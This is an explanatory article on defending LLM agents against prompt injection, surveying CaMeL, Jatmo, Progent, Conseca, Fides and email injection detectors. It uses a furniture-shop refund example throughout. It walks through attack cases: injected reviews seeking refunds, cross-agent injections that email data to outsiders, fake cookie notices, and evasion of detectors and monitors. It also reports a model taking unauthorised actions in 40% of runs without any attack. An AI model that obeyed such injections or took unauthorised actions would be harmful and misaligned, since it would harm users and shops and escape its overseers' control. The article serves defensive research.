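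The measured benefit also depends on the model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so for that model the test shows only the defence's drawbacks. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 might still be vulnerable to stronger, adaptive attacks. That possibility is the main reason to accept those drawbacks in exchange for a guarantee that does not depend on the model's resistance.

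*EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL gave much less protection on a different test, Agent-SafetyBench. CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate across three models only from 17.2% to 15.9%. This may be because CaMeL stops outside text from adding steps but does little about a harmful step that the privileged model itself writes into the program.

### When the plan meets other agents and screens

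CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to summarise the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database could not change the reading agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator put the summary into its written instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. The messaging agent then wrote a program that also emailed the summary to an outsider.

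The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero but lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. A shop that splits its assistant into an email agent and a refund agent would also need to keep instructions and data separate when the two agents communicate.

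An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to plan for, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. Agents built this way retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

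Foerster and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit branches already in the program, without adding a step to the plan. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The quarantined model identifies it as a notice, the program follows its branch for closing notices, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's website. Policies are little help here because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked, whereas a refund call always pays out money.

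### A model trained for one task

An earlier defence, *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023), made the model itself specific to a single job. Language models first learn to continue text, then learn to follow instructions in a separate stage of training. *Jatmo* took a model that had not been through the second stage and trained it to do only that job.

In the notation introduced earlier, an ordinary application computes f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where sᵗ is the developer's instruction and xᵗ is the data. Jatmo replaces this with g(xᵗ), where *g* is a new model that can do only the task sᵗ describes. To train *g*, Piet and colleagues collected harmless examples of the data and had GPT-3.5-Turbo carry out the instruction on each one. They then trained *g* on the pairs of data and answer, without the instruction. For example, a model trained this way to summarise reviews needs no instruction, because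 summarising them is the only task it can do.

The Jatmo evaluation covered seven tasks, including review summaries, translation and code summaries. For each task, it used ten injections from a public competition and three written for the study, each placed at the start, middle or end of the data. The best injections succeeded in 87% of cases against GPT-3.5-Turbo and in less than 0.5% against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' answers were within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in quality, and training took no more than 400 examples per task. An attack counted as successful only if the output was just the attacker's chosen word, so the test missed some partial successes.

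Later results were less impressive. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) trained three small models in the same way to summarise reviews of beauty products, then attacked them with automatically varied injections. The attacks succeeded 9.7%, 11.1% and 25.0% of the time, compared with 100% against a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same data. Suri and McCrae suggest that models learn to follow instructions to some extent from tutorials and similar web pages, even without a separate training stage. The model that wrote the best summaries was also the easiest to attack, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

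Jatmo needs a new model for every instruction, which makes it unsuitable for open conversation. It also gives no protection against false statements in the data.

### The refund workflow, redesigned

Refunds at the furniture shop are regular enough that no model has to plan them. The developer can write the program once and use models only to read what customers send. The shop takes the refund tool away from its general assistant and handles each email about a refund as follows:

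1. Software matches the sender's address to an order and fetches the items, prices and dates. It leaves out the delivery note, because a buyer can type anything there.
2. A quarantined model reads this one email and fills in a form. It chooses the type of request from five options, the item from those on the order, and the fault from four options. The software rejects any other answer.
3. Another model call, also without tools, looks at the photograph and answers yes or no to whether it shows damage.
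4. An ordinary program checks the date of purchase and whether the shop has already refunded the item. It takes the amount from the order record and returns the money to the original method of payment. If the amount is above a limit, a member of staff decides.
5. Software fills in a standard reply and sends it to the address on the order.

This design combines several of the patterns. Separate models read the email and the photograph and give restricted answers, as in map-reduce. The steps are fixed before anyone's text arrives, as in plan-then-execute, but by a programmer rather than a model. The reply contains none of the customer's words, as in context-minimisation.

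For an order of three items, the form has 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 possible versions, or 120 with the answer about the photograph. The developer can run all 120 through the program before launch and check the results. No email can produce a version outside this set. Developers can't test a prompt full of rules this way, because nobody can list every text that might appear in the context.

The man with the £140 bookcase can no longer get a refund through his review, because the assistant that reads reviews has no way to issue one. If he emails to claim that the shop has recalled the bookcase, the form has no field for that claim. If the shop added "recalled" as a type of fault, the program would check the bookcase against the shop's own list of recalls.

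The same form would work in a chat window, with a login in place of the sender's address. A customer could spend an hour trying to persuade the assistant to make an exception, but her arguments could affect only her choices on the form.

The redesigned system handles fewer requests on its own. It cannot match the email of someone who received a chair as a gift. It cannot offer a customer £20 off for a scratch she is willing to live with, and it may have trouble with an email about two damaged items. Staff have to deal with these cases, some of which the old agent could have settled in a minute.

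### What remains exposed

The man can still lie by writing that the bookcase arrived damaged and attaching a photograph of someone else's broken bookcase. The form will match his email, and the shop will pay. A human clerk could make the same mistake. The design limits the loss to the price of something he bought, and a prompt injection would gain him no more than lying does.

An injection can also change the answers on the form. If an order contains a £60 chair and a £900 sofa, hidden text in the email or the photograph could make the model select the sofa instead of the chair. A limit above which refunds go to staff would catch this, but it might not catch a switch from the chair to a £90 lamp.

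The first step depends on the sender's address, which an attacker could forge or take over. Refunds go only to the original payment method, so the attacker could not collect the money, though he could still cost the shop money. Changing the delivery address is more dangerous because the attacker would receive the furniture, so it also requires a code sent to the customer's phone.

False content in a permitted message is harder to prevent. Suppose that for unusual cases the quarantined model writes a short note to the shop's staff. An attacker who influences the note can insert a false claim that a manager has already approved the refund. The note arrives through the shop's own system, so an employee may trust it more than the email. Tallam and Miller describe the same danger in an assistant that summarises a document and repeats a hidden instruction to a person, who then acts on it. The shop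 can reduce the risk by showing staff the customer's original words, clearly labelled as the customer's, beside the order record.

The assistant that answers questions about reviews can still repeat the false recall, because the refund controls do not affect what it says. Fixed categories would prevent this, but the assistant could then no longer tell customers what reviewers wrote.

### Use in products

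The published tests do not establish how widely companies use these designs in 2026. The 2026 evaluations of CaMeL only tested what the design can do, by running research systems on benchmarks. In 2025, Tallam and Miller of the company SentinelAI still described CaMeL as an academic prototype. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's authors, lists AI Sequrity Company as his affiliation on two of the 2026 papers that extend it, which suggests commercial interest but is not evidence of customers.

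The simpler patterns would be hard to count, because a shop that limits its chatbot to a menu of six actions may regard this as ordinary software design and never describe it as a defence against prompt injection.

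## Who writes the policy for each task, and what if the task is not known in advance?

Software can enforce a policy, but a person or a model has to write it. For the furniture shop, a developer can write one policy for each workflow. Users of browser, coding and personal assistants decide what the assistant should do next, so nobody can write a complete policy beforehand. These agents depend on rules that a model writes for each request, rules about where data came from, or asking the user.

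### What changes when software enforces the rules

The developer can test a refund limit in the payment software before launch and expect the same result afterwards, whatever a review contains. The developer can also add rules without weakening the old ones, because the software looks up only the refund rules when the agent calls the refund tool. By contrast, a model follows its system prompt less reliably as the prompt gets longer.

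Writing the rules still takes knowledge of the business. Someone has to know that an address change is possible only until the van leaves, and that people sometimes receive chairs as gifts. Rules can also conflict. Software resolves conflicts in a fixed order, so the outcome is predictable but not necessarily right. If it checks prohibitions first, it always refuses the woman who asks from her own email account about her husband's sofa.

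The developer no longer has to check whether each new model follows the rules, but still has to write the right rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats writing policies and enforcing them as separate areas of research, and recommends that tests examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. An agent may have never paid a false refund only because it has not yet received an email that would trick it into paying one.

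### Rules that a person writes

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a small language for rules on tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it under certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a refusal. For the customer whose £60 chair arrived with a cracked leg, the shop's rules might look roughly like this:

```
forbid issue_refund when { amount > 200 }, fallback: ask staff
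allow  issue_refund when { order == 4417 and amount <= 60 }
allow  send_email   when { to == "customer@example.com" }
```

The top line is a standing rule for every task, and the other two apply only to this claim. The software checks prohibitions before permissions, so a task's own rules can never permit what a standing rule forbids. It also blocks any call that matches neither a prohibition nor a permission. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask a person, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

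Broader rules need less writing. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) includes a rule that blocks every tool above the lowest sensitivity level if untrusted retrieved content triggers the call. This rule would stop the refund that the man with the £140 bookcase requests in his review. If the shop counted customer email as untrusted content, the rule would also block every legitimate refund requested by email, so the shop would have to write exceptions.

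It also helps if whoever writes the rules knows the tools. On Agent Security Bench, Progent with rules written by a model cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a tool with a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate one. Rules written by the researchers, who knew which tools to trust, stopped every attack. A company would likewise know which of its own tools to trust.

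### How much the quality of the rules matters

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared four increasingly strict monitors (software outside the model that checks every tool call). They wrote 33 variants of harmful calls, using tricks such as an extra recipient in a list or a web address that resembles an approved one, and counted how many each monitor would let through. They also ran 156 attacks per defence on each of two small open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

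| Monitor | Harmful variants admitted | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for one task, with limits on confidential data | 1 of 33 | 1% | 8% |

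The simple and stricter checks did equally well against the two models, which did not vary the form of their calls. In a simulation where the attacker did vary the form, attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time against the simple checks and 30.8% of the time against the stricter ones. A developer who tests only ordinary attacks could therefore miss the difference.

All the attacks that passed the strictest monitor came from one task. The agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings, and the injection made it write a false one. A monitor can check where a report goes, but that doesn't show whether its contents are true.

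The low figures in the bottom row come partly from the design of the test. The permissions exactly matched the researchers' definition of an authorised action, so the experiment measured how well a correct policy works, not how hard it is to write one. In a simulation of incomplete policies, the average harm from a fully compromised model was 0.69 on a scale of 10 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being included, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%.

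The monitor unexpectedly helped the smaller model complete more tasks. This model took unauthorised actions in 40% of test runs even without an attack, and blocking them raised the share of tasks it completed from 50% to 71%. For the larger model, a generic defence that combined marking with a detector did better than the monitor. It stopped every attack without reducing the number of tasks completed, but Aljumaily and colleagues used fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

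### Rules that a model writes for each request

A person cannot write rules for every request a user might make of a general assistant. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. Shi, He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's latest to-do email.

1. From this request, the policy model allows only a search for Alice's email.
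2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes to allow the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model restricts posts to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection about forwarding the inbox to an outsider. If it fools the policy model, that model proposes to allow outgoing email.

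Ordinary software compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, does the comparison. Step 3 passes. Steps 2 and 4 add permissions, so they need approval from the user or from an automatic rule that the user has set. An injection can therefore never expand the policy silently. But the solver has no way to tell that step 2 is honest and step 4 is an attack, since in both cases an email has led to a request for more tools.

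On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained utility. The software approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. Because the solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing, the result is evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules. The policy GPT-4o wrote from the user's request alone, without later revisions, brought the rate down to 2.5%. With a human reviewer the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never approve a malicious address or unrestricted payments.

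Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a real user would see few requests for them. Attacks designed to make the policy model allow more tools succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones. On AgentDyn, however, Progent blocked almost everything useful.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a more cautious system called Conseca. Its policy model writes the rules once, before the agent starts, using only the user's request and context that the developer considers trustworthy, such as the date, the user's contacts and the names of files. The model never receives the contents of an email, so an injection there cannot influence the policy.

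They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks that they had written for a simulated computer, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent.

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five runs | Blocked inappropriate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was obeying a planted email in which an employee asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the requests in her urgent emails. A detector that reads only the email cannot tell these cases apart. However, the test had 20 tasks and one planted email, so it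 is only a demonstration.

### When a generated rule is too loose or too tight

One of Conseca's published example rules has both faults. The user, Alice, asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy allows the agent to send an email if the sender's name contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent".

The condition on the recipient is too loose, because it would also match an address at a longer domain that begins with "work.com". Aljumaily and colleagues include this kind of trick among their 33 variants. The condition on the subject is too strict, because an honest reply with the subject "Re: server down" would fail. The policy model also writes a reason for each rule so that people can check it. Here it wrote that recipients are limited to Alice's known work contacts, but the rule doesn't enforce that limit. A user who read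 only the reason would approve a looser rule than she intended. The rule comes from a prototype, and Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language as future work.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured similar errors in Rego, a language for general authorisation rules. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies that should have denied something had incorrect denial rules. Of the policies that depended on who owned a record, 60% lacked the ownership condition. In one kind of error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. The shop's equivalent would be a rule that lets any customer, not just the buyer, claim a refund for an order.

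Such rules can run without an error message, so a developer has to test what they permit. The percentages describe the simple method that the paper aimed to improve and concern general access rules, so they are not an error rate for agents. They still show why someone who knows what a policy should forbid needs to check it, even when it looks complete.

Rules that are correct for each single call can still allow a harmful sequence of calls. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca's rules ignore earlier actions, so they could allow each of a thousand emails that together flood an inbox. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could anticipate the rules and propose a series of harmless-looking actions that together do harm. It also objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes a safe policy model.

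Conseca's designers accept that it cannot foresee what to allow when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, because its policy model is not allowed to read the email. Progent's policy model is allowed to read it, but then someone has to approve the extra permissions. Neither system can get the information it needs from an untrusted email without having to decide whether to trust it.

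### Rules about where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions an agent may take. This can reduce the number of rules the developer has to write. For an agent with ten tools that read untrusted content and ten that act, the developer can label 20 tools instead of deciding whether to allow each of the 100 possible flows from a reading tool to an acting tool.

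Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data *x* and *y* into *z*, the software computes

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔ selects the more restrictive result. Trusted and untrusted data together are untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Following untrusted data in this way is called taint tracking. Once the agent has read a review, the software treats everything the agent then writes as tainted, whether or not the review contained an injection.

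Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider two policies sufficient for most practical cases. The agent may take a consequential action if it decided to do so in a trusted context. It may also send data out if every recipient has permission to read it. So after reading reviews, the shop's agent could still email a summary to staff but could not issue a refund.

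That protects the shop from the man with the bookcase, but it also prevents the agent from refunding any customer whose email it has read. The label is accurate, because anyone can write to the shop, but it doesn't show that some strangers have a right to a refund. The developer has to add this knowledge as exceptions, and so has to make some of the decisions that labels had made unnecessary.

Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, reduces the problem by storing untrusted data in named variables, hidden from the planning model, as in Willison's dual LLM pattern. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, Fides's can open a variable and read the text, but doing so taints its context and restricts what it can do afterwards.

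With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With its policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides, so hiding the data was not enough without rules about what the agent could do with it.

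To-do lists are still difficult because the agent must read untrusted text to find out which actions to take. If an email lists ten actions, a labelled agent may have to ask the user for approval ten times. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can instead ask the user to endorse the email once. The software then treats the email as trusted, and the agent carries out all ten actions. This avoids nine interruptions, but if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, her endorsement covers that item too.

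Prudentia also gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans that would need approval. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than Fides did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on WASP, a test of web agents whose tasks can all be planned in advance.

Kolluri and colleagues also question how earlier studies measured the loss of usefulness from such defences. Those studies compared a protected agent that worked alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its important actions. When the researchers counted approvals instead, even a basic system of labels needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals, with no loss of completed tasks. This is a fair objection to the claim that strict enforcement always makes agents less useful. However, no people took part in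 the experiment, and the researchers assumed that users would approve whatever a successful task required.

### A detector built for email

Developers can also build knowledge of a domain into a detector. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes one built for email assistants and trained partly on about 460,000 injection attempts from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge whose data Microsoft released. Only 0.72% of these attempts succeeded completely, because the assistant had to retrieve the email, the email had to get past the defences, and the assistant then had to send the right content to the right address.

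The detector estimates the risk at several of these stages. It also compares the user's request with the email, for example to see whether the email asks for a message that the user did not request. A simple statistical model combines the results into one score. With a strict threshold, the detector's average F1 across five test sets was 0.406, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.)

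The detector has a serious weakness that the average does not show. The table gives its results on harmless texts that contain suspicious words and on an NVIDIA dataset of attacks covering nine domains.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | NVIDIA attacks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email detector, strict threshold | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Email detector, threshold for human review | 27.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to judge each text | 1.5% | 75.2% |

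The general model also had the higher average F1. The email detector is cheaper and can run on a company's own computers. At the strict threshold, it did better on one of the five sets. But its training on email did not carry over well to other kinds of agent, and an attacker who knew how it worked could lower an email's score by repeating harmless words such as "please" and "design".

Some domain knowledge did help. When Hashmi and colleagues trained the text classifier on harmless lookalikes, the share of them it flagged fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. A shop could use its own honest emails in the same way. The researchers also found that predicting the recipient of a tool call was easier than predicting whether an email would trigger one, which they take as a reason to check the call's arguments. That result is weaker than its F1 of 0.939 suggests. The same predictions scored only 0.625 on a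 measure where guessing scores 0.5, probably because most of the calls had the same kind of recipient.

### What general agents do instead

Developers of general agents can restrict the ways an agent affects the world even if they do not know what it will do. OpenAI describes this as looking for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

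ChatGPT has a control called Safe Url, which checks whether a link or similar request would send a third party information the assistant obtained in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same control to pages that its Atlas browser opens and to searches by Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

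These controls work for any user request, and they address the kind of data theft that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak made possible. They are less relevant to harm that involves no leak, such as a false answer, a bad purchase or a deleted file. OpenAI's description gives no figure for how often Safe Url detects a leak.

Coding agents can damage files as well as leak them. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking and requires approval for the others. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask before consequential actions such as running code. The researchers criticise these products for using imperfect heuristics to decide when to ask, which can interrupt the user unnecessarily or miss an action that needs approval. A rule that allows all reading is less safe than it looks, because fetching a web page can also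 send data out.

Narrow credentials limit the damage when other controls fail. A programmer can give an agent a key that works for only one project and expires after an hour. The attack on Cline began through an agent that sorted incoming bug reports, a job that does not require credentials that could lead to production releases. To set these limits, the programmer needs some idea of the agent's job but does not have to predict what an attacker will write.

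### Whether people read what they approve

A request for approval protects the user only if she reads it and can judge it. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that people may grant phone apps too many permissions just to make them work. Aljumaily and colleagues cite interviews in which security analysts reported burnout and the burden of checking alarms. Both findings make approval fatigue likely among people who use agents, but neither measures it in that setting. The studies of Progent, Prudentia and the monitors all assumed how a human reviewer would behave instead of using a real one.

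Aljumaily and colleagues at least state theirs precisely. In their simulation, a reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where *L* is the average number of honest requests per task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. At L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones. The numbers are guesses, so they cannot tell a company how many requests its staff can handle.

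Repeated requests help an attacker even if the reviewer never tires. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who can trigger 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. In the simulation, a compromised model with no monitor carried out severe actions in 92.6% of cases when the reviewer did not tire, and in 100% under the standard assumptions about fatigue. Under those assumptions, a limit of one request per task lowered the rate to 17.3%, but it also reduced the share of honest tasks completed by about four percentage points.

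How easily a person can judge a request also depends on its content. The shop's employee can easily judge whether to refund £60 for a particular chair. But before approving broader email permissions for the agent, she would have to work out what an attacker could do with them.

### Narrow the agent or accept the risk

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would restrict each agent to a particular kind of task. Tsai and Bagdasarian keep the general agent but narrow its permissions for each request, arguing that policies must become more specific as an agent encounters more contexts. For example, a browser agent comparing lamp prices for a user doesn't need access to her email or saved payment card, so software can withhold both until she asks for something else.

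Narrowing the policy works less well when a request is open-ended. A user who asks an agent to deal with her inbox may want it to reply, pay bills and change appointments, and she may not know which until it has read her mail. A policy broad enough for all of this leaves many actions for an attacker to exploit, while a narrow one makes her approve so many actions that the agent saves her little work.

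OpenAI accepts that some attacks will deceive an agent and recommends the controls that a company would apply to a human employee in the same position. Recent results, such as the browser test in which no attack got past Claude Opus 5 with all its safeguards, give this position some support. For a user who only wants to compare prices, the remaining risk may be smaller than the risk of shopping without help.

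The comparison with an employee has limits, because companies that use the same model may all be vulnerable to the same injection. It also matters who bears the loss. A shop can decide to accept a few false refunds, but its customers have not agreed to have their addresses leaked.

The two positions therefore differ most over agents that can do serious or irreversible harm, but they overlap even there, because Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written rules and to require the user's confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. The National Cyber Security Centre goes further, advising that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable. A reasonable example would be an agent that could be made to open a smart lock by instructions in an email.

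Official catalogues help developers find risks, but they cannot supply a particular company's rules. Aljumaily and colleagues name two that cover prompt injection: the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute, and OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which lists risks specific to agents. They also draw on NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which no component gets access merely because it is inside the system. For an agent, this means checking each tool call, even when it comes from the company's own model.

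For an agent near industrial equipment, the researchers suggest a list of permitted tools for each task, numerical limits on every setting it can change, and no way to send data out after it has read anything confidential. Staff would review only what software cannot decide, such as whether a report is true, and the agent could make only a fixed number of requests for approval. Strict rules suit such equipment better than an inbox because engineers can list its settings and safe ranges in advance. The researchers have not yet tested this in a working plant.
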